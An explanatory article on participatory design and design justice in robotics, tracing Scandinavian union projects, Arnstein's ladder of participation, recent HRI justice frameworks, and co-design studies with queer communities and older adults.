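# Participatory design and design justice: how communities help decide what robots value and do

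## What participatory design and design justice are

Participatory design means designing a technology together with the people who will use it or live with its effects, and giving them a share in the decisions. It grew out of projects that Scandinavian trade unions and computer scientists ran in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers were arriving in factories and newspaper offices. Design justice is a newer approach from the United States, whose supporters want marginalised communities to lead design work and designers to account for whom a product benefits and whom it harms. Both are relevant to robots because designing a robot to work among people raises questions that engineering alone cannot settle.

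A care-home robot that hands out medicine might detect that a resident has left a pill in the cup. It could alert the nurse, message the resident's daughter, remind the resident again, or do nothing. Some residents would want their families to know. Others would find the message intrusive, or would accept it for heart medicine but not for a sleeping tablet. Better sensors would not settle which response is right. Leaving the rule out is also a choice by the manufacturer, because a robot with no rule for missed pills does nothing every time. If the manufacturer offers a settings menu instead, someone still has to choose the defaults, and someone in the care home will control the settings.

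This hypothetical case helps define five terms. A *value* is an ideal that many different actions can serve. Privacy is a value, and the robot can serve the resident's privacy by staying silent, asking before it sends a message, or telling only the nurse. A *norm* is a narrower instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which members of a community demand of one another and mostly follow. An example is "don't discuss a resident's medicines with relatives unless the resident agrees." Researchers have since given norms a formal definition that a robot can store. The robot's *specification* is the set of rules, goals, examples or settings that determine what it does, and could include "remind twice, then page the duty nurse." The *end users* are the people who operate the robot or whom it serves, usually without technical training. Here they are the nurse who fills the dispenser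 and the resident who takes the pill. The *affected community* also includes the daughter who gets a message at midnight and the care assistant whose rounds now appear in the robot's log, though neither of them ever operates it.

### Whose norms enter by default

By default, the people who build a robot make these choices. *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?* (Tanqueray and Larsson, 2023) gives some evidence of how they do so. It combines a week of observation at the 2021 conference on human-robot interaction (HRI, the study of how people and robots deal with each other) with three long interviews with developers. The only law or guideline any of the three knew of was the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. One joked that his robot had a button on it because of the law, and he did not know why.

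The developers relied on their own judgement and on each other rather than on formal rules. One looked to the conference for solutions and then tried her ideas out on colleagues, a habit the pandemic had strengthened. When developers did not know a field, they consulted whichever person or institution seemed right. A team making robots for children in hospital asked the medical staff what they needed and then showed them a prototype, but also asked the children what they thought. One interviewee described his part in such work as finding out how the robot best gets "the information that the medical researcher wants".

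Tanqueray and Larsson acknowledge that three interviews and one online conference cannot establish how a whole field works. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer with no rule for missed pills would probably ask the care home's managers or doctors for one, and they have their own reasons for wanting a complete record.

For *Robots in society, society in robots*, Šabanović (2010) observed laboratories and exhibitions and interviewed 40 robotics researchers in Japan and the United States between 2005 and 2007. The dominant view she heard was that laboratories invent and society accepts the result and adapts. At a round table in 2007, for example, a Toyota representative proposed putting electronic tags on household doors because robots have trouble distinguishing the lavatory from the refrigerator.

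Her alternative is *mutual shaping*, the idea that designers build their assumptions about social life into a robot, which then changes the social life around it. Her example of the first is GRACE, a robot that wandered round a 2005 AI conference asking for directions to someone in a pink hat. Its team was surprised to see in its videos that people preferred to deal with the robot in groups. Her example of the second is research on the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which found that teenagers and men who had done no cleaning began to do some once the machine was in the house.

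Šabanović concludes from this that users should take part early. By the time a prototype is ready to test, its makers have paid for hardware and software and settled their disagreements, so the design is hard to change. She grants that mutual shaping is a description and doesn't directly yield design recommendations; she extrapolates the case for early involvement from it. The stronger claim, that people are *entitled* to share in the decisions, comes from labour politics.

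### Unions, workers and the UTOPIA project

That claim starts from ordinary democratic theory. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn, who led the UTOPIA project described below, argues that every human has the right to participate equally in decisions about his or her life, and that this right applies at work too. He also argues, more practically, that skilled workers know things about their work that a system designer does not, and that systems designed without the workers are often hard to use.

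In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began its own research on computer-based planning systems, with help from the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. The original plan copied the studies that consultants did for managers. Two researchers and two union officials would investigate, and local branches at four workplaces would act as reference groups. But the union's people could not apply the findings to their daily work, so the local branches began choosing the problems themselves. Groups of workers met at least twice a week to study them, and the researchers assisted. The best-known result was a series of "data agreements". Under the national agreement of April 1975, Norwegian employers had to tell workers' representatives about planned computer systems, in language non-specialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect.

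DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, found that seats on a committee could give a union little influence. The State Railways wanted to introduce a planning system, ISA-KLAR, at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system broke repair jobs into steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, and prescribed their order, timing and tools. Management put at least one union representative on each of its project groups. But the union's chance of influencing the system through these groups was, in Ehn's words, "more or less illusory", because they discussed technical matters and never got to how the shop should plan its work.

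So the union set up an investigation group of 14 people, advised by the DEMOS researchers. The group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the union and management agreed on its design and use, and management officially accepted this. Repair workers then drew up their own scheme, in which everyone would learn every stage of the job and teams would plan their own work. They argued that the scheme showed the shop could run well without ISA-KLAR. Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required an employer to negotiate with the union before making major changes in production, but the employer could still make the final decision if the talks failed.

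Experiences like this one convinced the researchers that workers could bargain only within the limits of existing machines. UTOPIA, which the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated in 1981, was an attempt to design new ones. The union's members laid out newspaper pages and processed images, work that computers were taking over. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005) recounts that the occupation was in danger of disappearing in Britain and the United States. An average of 15 people worked on the project, including five union members.

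The designers first described the future system to the graphic workers with diagrams of information flows, but this didn't work. They then switched to mock-ups, which Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list in *Co-operative Design* as wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. The workers laid out pages as though the equipment worked, which let them contribute their craft knowledge to the design by doing the job rather than describing it. This kind of joint work between professionals and non-professionals is now commonly called *co-design*.

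In 1983 the UTOPIA project published requirement specifications that unions could use when bargaining over new equipment, and the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet ran a pilot of the image system. Bødker and colleagues think the method mattered more than the tool. It is harder to say whether UTOPIA saved jobs. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent in Sweden than in English-speaking countries. But Sweden also had strong unions and new labour laws, and a comparison between countries cannot separate these causes.

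The methods of participatory design spread more widely than its politics. Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues reported that most developers paid at least lip service to involving users early, but said they themselves had become "more of designers than of politicians". They admit that in a later project with the Danish labour inspectorate, they sometimes worked with a group without much concern for its members' standing in the organisation, and that a friendly atmosphere made this easy to overlook.

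### What design justice adds

Costanza-Chock (2020) argues in *Design Justice* that participatory design in the United States has, at worst, shrunk to a way of collecting product ideas, which companies then sell back to the people who supplied them. The book builds on the work of a network of practitioners. In summer 2015, thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers held a workshop at the Allied Media Conference in Detroit, where they wrote a draft that became a set of ten principles over the next three years.

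Under the Design Justice Network's principles (2018), designers should centre the voices of those whom a design directly affects, and put its impact on the community before their own intentions. They should act as facilitators, treating everyone as an expert in their own lived experience, and share their knowledge and tools. Change should emerge from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process, with sustainable outcomes that the community leads and controls. Before seeking new solutions, designers should look for what already works locally, including traditional and indigenous practices. Design should aim to heal and empower communities, help free them from exploitation, and reconnect people to the earth and to each other.

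Design justice calls for communities to lead design projects. In a project on gentrification, a conventional team might bring together long-time residents, wealthier newcomers, landlords, developers and city officials, but keep the key decisions for itself. A design justice team might consult all of these groups during its research, but would then work under the leadership of organisations that represent the people displacement harms most. Costanza-Chock also wants those communities to own the results and share in the profit and credit.

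Part of the reason is that a system can work well for most people and still harm a few. At US airports, the operator of a body scanner presses a button for male or female, and software compares the traveller's shape with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, sets off the alarm whichever button the operator presses, and then has to submit to a search. Most travellers don't know the scanner works this way, so a design workshop with typical passengers would probably have missed the problem.

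Looking at one group at a time can also miss harms. Costanza-Chock takes this point from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who in 1989 discussed a discrimination case that Black women had brought against General Motors. The court saw no discrimination against women, because the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people, because it hired Black men. This left the Black women with no claim. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru later found, similarly, that facial analysis software did worst on images of Black women.

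Design justice also allows for not building a system at all. Costanza-Chock argues that in many cases this is the right choice, and that making the system more inclusive would miss the point. Sometimes the reason is that something simpler would do. In a study Costanza-Chock helped run, one practitioner recalled an iPad self-assessment tool for elderly people that failed completely, while a brochure for the same purpose did much better. This is one person's recollection, but the repair workers in Örebro had said much the same about ISA-KLAR some forty years earlier, so refusal is not new to participatory design. Design justice makes refusal an option from the outset, and roboticists have since written versions of the approach for their own field.

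In both traditions, it is hard to establish who speaks for a "community". Ehn concedes that unions are divided between skilled and unskilled workers and between men and women, and that a union's head office can be far removed from the shop floor. Costanza-Chock proposes working with community organisations that members of marginalised groups lead and can hold to account. This is better than letting the designer pick the participants, but somebody still has to check whether the organisation speaks for the people it claims to represent.

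### Arnstein's ladder

People can call almost any project participatory, so it helps to have a scale, and the usual one comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it, and graded it on a ladder of eight rungs. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and took many of her examples from it.

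| Rung | What people can do | Example from Arnstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | Officials used citizens' advisory committees to promote urban renewal plans |
| 2. Therapy | Accept treatment for their supposed failings | A baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home; the local agency offered the father child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | Hear what officials intend | In Providence, residents endorsed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one after a technical lecture they did not understand |
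| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Mothers told surveys they wanted playgrounds, unaware that free health insurance was a possible option |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while others decide | A few hand-picked poor residents sat on boards whose majority could outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | A Philadelphia residents' organisation was given five of eleven seats and reviewed plans before they went to the city council |
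| 7. Delegated power | Hold the dominant say over a plan | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation had eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
| 8. Citizen control | Govern the programme | Farmers in ten Alabama counties ran a marketing cooperative through an elected board |

Arnstein classed the two lowest rungs of her ladder as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and the top three as citizen power. The important boundary is between placation, the highest rung of tokenism, and partnership, the lowest rung of citizen power. Below it, officials may listen to people but keep the right to decide. She considered consultation alone a sham because it doesn't assure people that anyone will act on what they say. Critics now call it participation-washing when a project advertises the involvement of people who could change little or nothing.

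The ladder can be applied to robots by asking who can change the specification. In the care home, a leaflet explaining when the robot will alert families is informing, and a questionnaire is consultation. A residents' panel that the manufacturer can overrule is placation, even if it meets often. Partnership begins when nobody can change the rule without the residents' agreement. UTOPIA is hard to place because workers and designers were equals within the project, but employers made the final decisions at the newspapers. Costanza-Chock handles such cases by plotting the ladder against the phases of a project, so a project can be on different rungs at different times.

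A project's rung on Arnstein's ladder does not determine whether its result is good. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. When the planners consulted the residents, they learned that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and both groups agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein also reports arguments against full community control, which she says are "not to be taken lightly". They include higher cost, lower efficiency and the risk that a community gains control without enough money to succeed.

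She acknowledged that the ladder would need perhaps 150 rungs to cover real programmes, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. A government study found that in most Model Cities programmes, the residents who took part came mainly from the upwardly mobile working class, and the plans they accepted were unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young or the poorest. Similarly, a care home that let its five most active residents decide the missed-pill rule would stand near the top of the ladder, but the rule might not reflect the views of the other residents.

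## Design justice frameworks for robotics

Interactive whiteboards improve pupils' learning, but in the United States they widened the gap between rich and poor pupils because wealthier schools got more of them. In *Robots for Social Justice (R4SJ)*, Zhu, Wen and Williams (2024) warn that classroom robots could do the same. A robot tutor might help every child who uses it and still harm society if only well-funded school districts can afford one.

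A normal trial of the robot would miss the problem because it would include only pupils in participating schools. Since 2022, roboticists have published several frameworks for catching such problems while planning a robot. The frameworks consist mostly of questions that a research team answers about its own project, and the team decides whether to act on the answers.

### Robots for Social Justice

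Zhu and colleagues built their framework on Engineering for Social Justice, an approach to training engineers that Jon Leydens and Juan Lucena set out in their 2017 book *Engineering Justice*. Its goal is for engineers to work alongside a community on solutions that enhance people's capabilities, in line with that community's own priorities. It has five principles:

1. Listening contextually: engineers start by hearing a community's struggles, concerns and wishes, and empathising with them.
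2. Identifying structural conditions: they work out how race, gender, income and similar conditions limit what the community's members can do or hope for, and what limits the engineers themselves.
3. Acknowledging political agency and mobilising power: they find out what political influence the community has, what influence they have, and how to use both.
4. Increasing opportunities and resources: together with the community, they identify what could improve, for example in health, education, housing or employment.
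5. Reducing imposed risks and harms: they consider how the risks of a solution would fall on different parts of the community.

The word "capabilities" comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. She uses it for what people are actually able to do and be, and she lists ten capabilities.

| Capability | What a person is able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a normal human lifespan |
| Bodily health | Live in good health, with adequate food and shelter |
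| Bodily integrity | Move freely, live free from assault, and make sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Imagine, think, reason and create, with the help of an adequate education |
| Emotions | Feel and explore emotions towards others, including justified negative ones |
| Practical reason | Reflect on what is good and pursue goals accordingly |
| Affiliation | Live with others and care about them, and enjoy respect without discrimination |
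| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and play |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and find work |

Zhu and colleagues argue that a research team has to name both a capability and a community. A robot that brought the members of a group closer together would enhance affiliation even if the group were organised white supremacists, so the team must say whose affiliation it means. Naming only the community leaves open how the robot would benefit it. They concede that the list of capabilities raises questions they don't answer, including who decides what belongs on it and how much of a capability is enough.

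To find out how much HRI research already fitted these principles, they reviewed all 521 papers presented at the field's main conference from 2012 to 2022. They checked whether each paper addressed a specific community, had a motive that matched one of the ten capabilities, would itself help to enhance a capability, and included or cited an analysis of the community's needs. Engineers and HRI researchers did not count as a community, and neither did "people who happen to be interacting with a robot", so they excluded a paper on how drones can express emotion through their flight paths. A paper on robots for dementia carers met all four criteria because it described the carers' emotional burden and set out guidelines for robots that could ease it.

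Only 99 of the 521 papers specified a group of users. Of these, 90 considered what the group needed, and 79 of those, about 15 per cent of the total, tried to enhance at least one capability. The most common capability was "senses, imagination and thought", with 35 papers, including one on robots that teach children a second language. Bodily health had 21, affiliation 16, emotions 8 and play 4. Zhu and colleagues saw unexplored opportunities in play, practical reason, life, bodily integrity and other species.

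The range of communities was narrow too. Most of these papers aimed to help teachers, autistic children, people with certain disabilities, medical staff, or people in need of comfort and company. Communities of colour and low-income communities were missing, although Zhu and colleagues consider them the most systematically disadvantaged in American society. They suspect the gaps reflect the researchers' lives and their funders' priorities.

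The counts are rough. One author did all the coding and gave papers the benefit of the doubt. The review also puts the number of remaining papers at 417, which fits none of the totals above. But errors of this size would not change such a lopsided result.

A low count isn't necessarily a criticism of the papers. Research on how robots perceive the world, or on why people trust them, may help many communities later. Zhu and colleagues say all of their own work would fail at least one of the criteria. They object to treating trust or efficiency as good in itself. Undocumented migrants would need to trust a robot that gave them vital information, but techniques that build such trust could also help a police robot coerce people. A more efficient workplace robot might enrich shareholders without benefiting the staff who work beside it.

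They therefore make five recommendations. Researchers should specify the communities they intend to benefit and the capabilities they intend to enhance. They should base any claim that those communities value those capabilities on close listening, whether their own or others'. They should specify the structural conditions that shape the communities' priorities. They should also map how power is distributed within each community, between the community and other stakeholders, and between the engineers and everyone else.

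A team could follow all five recommendations without letting anyone outside the laboratory make a decision. It could cite another group's interviews, describe the power structure accurately and then build what it had planned. This falls far short of the Design Justice Network's principle that communities should lead and control the outcome. Zhu and colleagues allow it because, they say, joint design on a technology that is years from working wastes people's time at best, and at worst could put a half-finished and harmful product into use. A theorist may do better to cite people who have already listened to communities. They also suggest building robots that communities can reprogram for themselves. But they leave for future work what role researchers should play when they do work with a community, and much of the community's influence would depend on that role.

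### HRI Equitable Design and Feminist HRI

Ostrowski, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics, Equity, & Justice in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed two decades of HRI research and then adapted Costanza-Chock's design justice to robots. Their framework, HRI Equitable Design, keeps seven topics from the original: who gets to design, who benefits, whose values go into the product, how designers frame the problem, where design happens, who owns and profits from the result, and what stories people tell about it. It adds six more, with questions for each:

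- Entry and exit: how should researchers bring a robot into people's lives and take it away again, when the users may have come to depend on it?
- Autonomy: who owns the robot, and how much control should users have over it?
- Transparency: who benefits when people don't understand the system, and who suffers?
- Deception: which features deceive users, and who gains most from that?
- Futures: what good and bad effects could the robot have, and on whom?
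- Policies: which local, state or federal policies would support or protect the users?

Most of these additions concern what happens once the robot is among people, which the recommendations in *Robots for Social Justice* barely address. The MIT Media Lab's *HRI Equitable Design Workshops* turned the framework into a set of cards and a four-hour workshop for companies, academic laboratories and people who work on policy. Participants said they understood design justice better afterwards and could see themselves using the framework. This is evidence that the cards work as teaching material, but it doesn't show whether anyone went on to design a different robot.

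In *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction*, Winkle, McMillan and colleagues (2023) build on *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book about power in data science. They offer questions for researchers to ask themselves at every stage of design, research and development, to make them more sensitive to power and to individuals' goals and values. They deliberately avoid a fixed definition of Feminist HRI. HRI Equitable Design also covers who directs a project, and Robots for Social Justice includes the engineers in its map of power, but Winkle and colleagues go further by examining how researchers conduct themselves in the everyday running of studies.

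The three approaches overlap enough that researchers can combine them. In *From Actuators to Action* (2026), Zhu, Kerr and colleagues, including Winkle and Lucena, draw on both Feminist HRI and Engineering for Social Justice to develop principles for teaching robotics.

### The classroom robot under each framework

Suppose that a team has built a robot that teaches reading. Pupils who use it do better, and only well-funded districts can afford it.

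Under Robots for Social Justice, "pupils" would be too vague a community, because it covers rich and poor districts alike. The team might instead name the children of one underfunded district. The capability is clearly senses, imagination and thought. The team would then need evidence that families in the district value help with reading enough to want a robot. They might prefer a permanent teacher for a class that has had substitutes all year. The structural condition is the district's budget. The map of power would include the school board that approves purchases, the company that sets the price, and the researchers, who need schools for their study. A team that took these answers seriously would treat the price as a design requirement. It might build a cheaper robot, design one that several schools can share, or drop the project.

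HRI Equitable Design includes a question about who is missing from the target users, which would draw attention to the robot's price. It would also raise concerns besides price. Children may grow attached to the robot and lose it when the trial ends. The company may keep control of it after the school has paid. The robot's friendly manner may lead a six-year-old to think it likes her, which could help sales. The question about policies also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing the robot, such as a state grant for poorer districts.

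Feminist HRI would have the team examine the study itself, including why it tested the robot in the schools it did. If it chose well-funded schools because they had staff to spare for a research project, it favoured those schools before anyone set a price. The team would also ask who decided to measure success by reading scores, and whether the teachers and children had other goals.

With any of the three approaches, the team would probably find that the robot could widen the gap between schools, but it would still have to decide for itself who should get the robots if there are too few for everyone.

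### Nine people and a talking robot

Few studies have tried these frameworks with members of the public. In *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, Markelius (2024) ran a study in Gothenburg, Sweden, on social robots that use language models. Nine adults aged 18 to 40 took part, including two indigenous, three queer and two disabled people. Markelius did not claim that they represented anyone else, and recorded who was there and who was missing as part of the method.

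Each participant attended three individual sessions over two weeks. The robot was a Furhat, a head and shoulders with a projected face, and it used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to converse. In the first session, participants chose the robot's face from 27 options, along with its voice, gender, warmth and backstory. The software passed these settings to the language model as instructions, and participants then talked with the robot they had designed. In the later sessions, they decided where the robot would operate, what their relationship with it would be, how much control people should have over it, and what its terms of service should contain. Many of these topics came from HRI Equitable Design.

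The conversations upset six of the nine participants to some extent. One found the robot condescending, and another almost cried because talking to it felt so empty. An autistic participant disliked its constant eye contact. The robot's expressions matched its words in English and Swedish but seemed random in Swahili. Five complained about how it took turns in conversation, and one said that being talked over reminded her how often people interrupt her as a woman. Some of these faults belong to an old model, but a trial with typical users might well have missed the problems with eye contact or Swahili.

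Letting users make design choices shifted the risk of stereotyping from the developer to the user but did not remove it. Three participants were reluctant to choose the robot's name, race or gender because they feared reinforcing stereotypes. One of them said that leaving these out might not help, since people would fill them in from their own assumptions. Meanwhile, three participants chose a female face because they found it beautiful or pleasant to look at.

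All nine participants worried about what would happen to their data. Most agreed the robot could collect it if it stayed on the device and no third party could see it, including the company that made the robot. But these conditions did not bind Furhat Robotics or the supplier of the language model. Participants controlled the robot's personality for a few sessions, but they only gave opinions on its terms of service, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

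Markelius reports other limits. Some participants found topics such as terms of service and transparency hard to grasp. The robot had no set purpose, so concerns about mental health, for example, might have been different for a robot built as a coach. And when designers hand over part of the design to participants, it becomes less clear who is responsible if the robot does harm.

### Robots for queer communities

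Two papers from March 2026 draw on one community-led study in the United States, which combined an anonymous survey with two rounds of design workshops for queer participants. In *Queer Perspectives on Robots for Communities*, Nam, Yee and Korpan report that participants wanted a robot that was "friendly but not a friend" and that would help with practical things and introduce them to real people. One worried that a robot companion would stop people from looking for a queer community at all. Participants consistently chose robots that did not look human, and many found simulated affection intrusive or manipulative.

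Owning a robot designed for queer people may also out its owner, a risk that designers could easily overlook. One participant pointed out that a robot recording at a Pride parade could transcribe what passers-by said, including people who were not out. Participants disagreed about the remedy. Nam and colleagues suggest that these robots should also serve general needs, such as those of parents, so that the functions for queer users stay discreet.

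*Queer Perspectives on Equitable Robotics for Wellbeing* (Korpan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) turns the study's results into eight principles. A robot should have a clearly limited role. Users should enter their own names and pronouns, and the robot should never guess them. They should be able to see and delete what it remembers, and to adjust what it senses and does in different settings. It should make its sensing and decisions clear, process data on the device where possible, avoid simulating emotions, and adapt its presence to where it is and who else is there. Each principle comes with something to test. For example, researchers would test the first by checking whether users can accurately describe what the robot does and doesn't do. This makes the principles more practical than most of the questions in the general frameworks.

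Korpan and colleagues caution that their participants all lived in one country, and that what people say they want may not predict what they will accept at home. Other queer people have wanted something quite different. One of Markelius's participants, who had grown up queer in the Mormon church, designed a robot to be a friend, a mental health carer and a political "partner in crime". *Speculative Design of Equitable Robotics* (2025) includes a proposal for robots that express a queer identity, perhaps to support young people beginning to explore their own. Such a robot could comfort a teenager, but it could also out one whose family is hostile. A list of principles from one set of workshops can't settle whether the comfort is worth the risk for a given user, though letting users control the robot's behaviour would help.

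The participants also wanted queer communities to have the power to veto robot designs. Some proposed that members should learn about a robot and its likely effects and then vote on it. But Nam and colleagues found that people who talked readily about existing problems struggled to imagine alternatives. One said it was hard to imagine a robot in detail in an ideal world because corporations would not exist there.

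### Six conceptions of justice

All of this work uses words such as "equitable" and "just", but Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, object that researchers often don't say what they mean by them. Political philosophy offers several conceptions of justice that contradict one another. Researchers who don't choose between them end up relying on one by default, and may take it for the only one. Building on work by the philosopher Matti Häyry, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka distinguish six conceptions by who receives something, what they receive, and what gives them a claim to it.

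| Conception | Basis of the claim | Recipients | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Achievement, as the market measures it | Individuals in a society | Material goods |
| Socialism | Individual need, which society usually assesses collectively | Individuals in a society | Material goods |
| Fundamental rights | Being human | Everyone | Rights, liberties and capabilities |
| Utilitarianism | Need, measured impersonally to maximise the total good | Everyone | Well-being |
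| Communitarianism | Achievement by the community's own values | Members of a community | Well-being |
| Social justice | Need, as each group defines its own | Members of a group, especially a marginalised one | Rights, liberties and capabilities |

"Social justice" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It refers to a family of views holding that marginalised groups must be able to voice their own needs and have those needs met.

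The choice of conception can determine whether a system is built. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka place it closest to utilitarianism, because its scores estimate the harm that releasing someone might do. From a fundamental rights perspective, such a program may be one that should not be built, because people can contest an accusation about what they did but not a prediction of what they will do. Under social justice, the groups affected by its errors would help decide what the program measures and whether courts use it.

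They then apply the same three questions to Robots for Social Justice. The framework is clearest about the recipients, who are specific communities with their own struggles and preferences. Here it combines communitarianism with social justice. It is less clear about the goods to be distributed. The opportunities it would increase and the harms it would reduce could fit a utilitarian view of well-being, but some could also count as capabilities, which belong with fundamental rights and social justice. They write that the framework "takes no position" on the basis for distribution, even though equitable distribution is central to its definition of good engineering. They conclude that a framework that leaves such questions open, or makes inconsistent demands, will soon stop being useful in practice.

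Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka add two broader worries: that researchers export American assumptions to countries with different histories and institutions, and that people who hold unpopular views keep quiet and so seem rarer than they are, which is called a "spiral of silence". Their evidence for the spiral comes from a study of political scientists, so it is suggestive at best for people who design robots. They do not argue for any of the six conceptions, and they acknowledge that the six leave out non-Western ones.

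The criticism is too harsh about the goods, since Nussbaum's ten capabilities are a fairly explicit list of what people should receive. It also overstates the lack of a basis for distributing them. Zhu and colleagues want communities to gain opportunities that they lack because of structural conditions. This aim rules out the view that whatever the market produces is fair and suggests distribution according to need, but it doesn't provide a way to compare needs. For example, if one poor district has the lowest reading scores and another has asked for the robot, the framework offers no basis for choosing between them. Nussbaum gives part of an answer in her own theory, where she argues that everyone should reach a minimum level of each capability. Zhu and colleagues mention the problem of levels but leave it open, so the criticism is right on this point.

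### Dividing the robot's time

The missing basis would affect the robot's specification as well as its price. Suppose the classroom robot has thirty minutes to divide between two pupils. One would learn three new words every ten minutes, and the other, who is far behind, would learn one. A utilitarian robot that maximized the number of words learned would spend the whole time with the faster pupil, for a total of nine words instead of three. A socialist robot would spend it with the pupil who is behind, because that child needs the help more.

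A utilitarian could reply that counting words is a poor way to measure well-being, because each new word does more good for a child who can barely read. If a word were worth more than three times as much to the slower pupil, the two robots would behave alike. But somebody would have to choose that ratio, and the utilitarian robot would need to estimate how much each child would gain, so it would probably collect more data about the children.

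The robots could also go to different schools under the two conceptions. A utilitarian would place them where they did the most good for the money, which might be in well-funded schools if those schools had technicians to maintain the robots. A socialist would place them where pupils needed them most and have society share the cost.

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka suggest that a community could settle some of these conflicts itself. They reinterpret an earlier study of food networks, whose members buy and distribute food together. Sustainable food cost more than some members could pay, and a pizza-maker switched from organic to ordinary flour to keep costs down. The networks dealt with such problems one at a time. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka argue that naming the conceptions of justice behind these problems would have given members something to deliberate about and decide. They note that politics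 already works this way, since people who disagree about what equality means still negotiate, vote and write a working definition into law.

Letting the community decide seems feasible for the thirty minutes. Parents and teachers could compare the two rules, see what each would mean for a quick and a slow learner, and vote. This concrete choice would also be easier than the abstract topics that Markelius's participants found hard. But of the six conceptions, letting the community decide is closest to communitarianism, which makes a community's own values the standard, so it is not neutral between them. A defender of fundamental rights would say that every child is entitled to some of the robot's time, however the vote goes.

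The effect on children who go without robots is harder to address, because they are in another district. Parents in the well-funded district could deliberate carefully and agree unanimously to keep all their robots, but the families who lose out would have had no vote. Only a body with authority over both districts, such as a state legislature, could decide how to share the robots between them.

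## Older adults designing companion robots

In 2014, a group at Indiana University asked older people with depression to help design robots for their own homes. Depression in old age often brings physical decline, which can lead to a move into an institution, and the group hoped that a suitable robot might delay this. *Steps Toward Participatory Design of Social Robots* (Lee, Šabanović et al., 2017) draws on the project to develop a method that treats older adults as designers rather than consumers.

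### The Indiana workshops

The first round involved five patients of a healthcare provider in rural Indiana, two women and three men aged 58 to 71. All lived independently and had major depression alongside a physical illness such as diabetes or chronic pain. Two therapists, two rehabilitation specialists and a care coordinator also took part. The director of one of the provider's facilities helped the researchers find both groups.

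The researchers first interviewed the staff, showing them videos of existing robots and asking which ones would be useful in their work. They also interviewed the patients at home about their health, relationships and use of technology, and looked around their homes. Four patients then came to a two-hour workshop, where they criticised videos of robots and tried out several real ones, including Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes seal-like sounds. At a second workshop, three patients and five researchers spent three hours designing new robots.

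Lee and colleagues call the principle behind this *mutual learning*. The patients learned what current robots could do before anyone asked them for designs, and the researchers learned what the patients' lives were like. The researchers' most productive question was what the patients would have liked help with at a time in the past month when they had felt sad or lonely. One had trouble lifting things and cleaning. Another wanted to curb his anger. The third said the big challenge was the coming Thanksgiving and Christmas, and the other two agreed.

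The patients asked mainly for company. They wanted a robot that would discuss the news and television, play games and eat with them. The man with the temper thought a robot could tell him to get his act together. A woman wanted it to know the weather and advise her on what to wear. It also had to be portable enough to take to the park or the doctor's, and need no looking after. The queer participants in Nam and colleagues' workshops, by contrast, wanted a friendly robot but did not want it to be a friend.

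These patients discussed robots without hesitation and said which ones they would buy, although people often expect older adults to be wary of robots. They were much less keen on programming. When the researchers demonstrated a simple way to program one of the robots, the patients thought it looked difficult, and one said he preferred not to use a computer. The researchers decided that the group was not ready for hands-on work. At the second workshop, two researchers drew robots while the patients described what they wanted and criticised the results. All three patients rejected the first drawing, a robotic coffee pot, as not humanlike enough. One said he would like his robot to resemble the singer Mariah Carey.

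Two patients also said they had volunteered before they fell ill and missed being useful to others. The designs that followed were for robots that helped the patients, so they did little to meet this need.

Only three patients took part, so their requests are a weak guide to what older people with depression want in general. The researchers also acknowledge that the patients came partly for the social contact, and people who attend a workshop because they are lonely will probably ask for a companion. The request is still genuine, but a regular lunch club might also have met it.

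### A year with the same people

In *How would you design a social robot?*, Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2021) of the MIT Media Lab describe a year-long design process with 28 participants. The participants first gave interviews and told stories from their own lives. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design* treats these stories as design material, where designers would usually invent a typical user. The participants next did exercises on how they made decisions, followed by an art session. They then hosted a robot, talked about the experience with the researchers, made quick prototypes and wrote design guidelines. In a final interview, they reflected on the whole process.

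The Indiana patients designed robots after trying some out for part of an afternoon. The main difference at MIT is that participants wrote their guidelines only after hosting a robot. They asked for reminders and suggestions, cognitive support, and messages and video calls.

They also wanted to help program robots, which the Indiana patients had disliked. The two groups differed in health and probably in other ways, so the extra time may not explain the difference. But the contrast suggests the Indiana researchers drew too broad a conclusion from one demonstration of one programming tool. In *Long-Term Co-Design Guidelines* (2021), the MIT team objects to the stereotype that older adults can't use technology, because it stops people from seeing them as contributors to design. A researcher who takes over the drawing and programming after one bad session could accidentally reinforce that stereotype.

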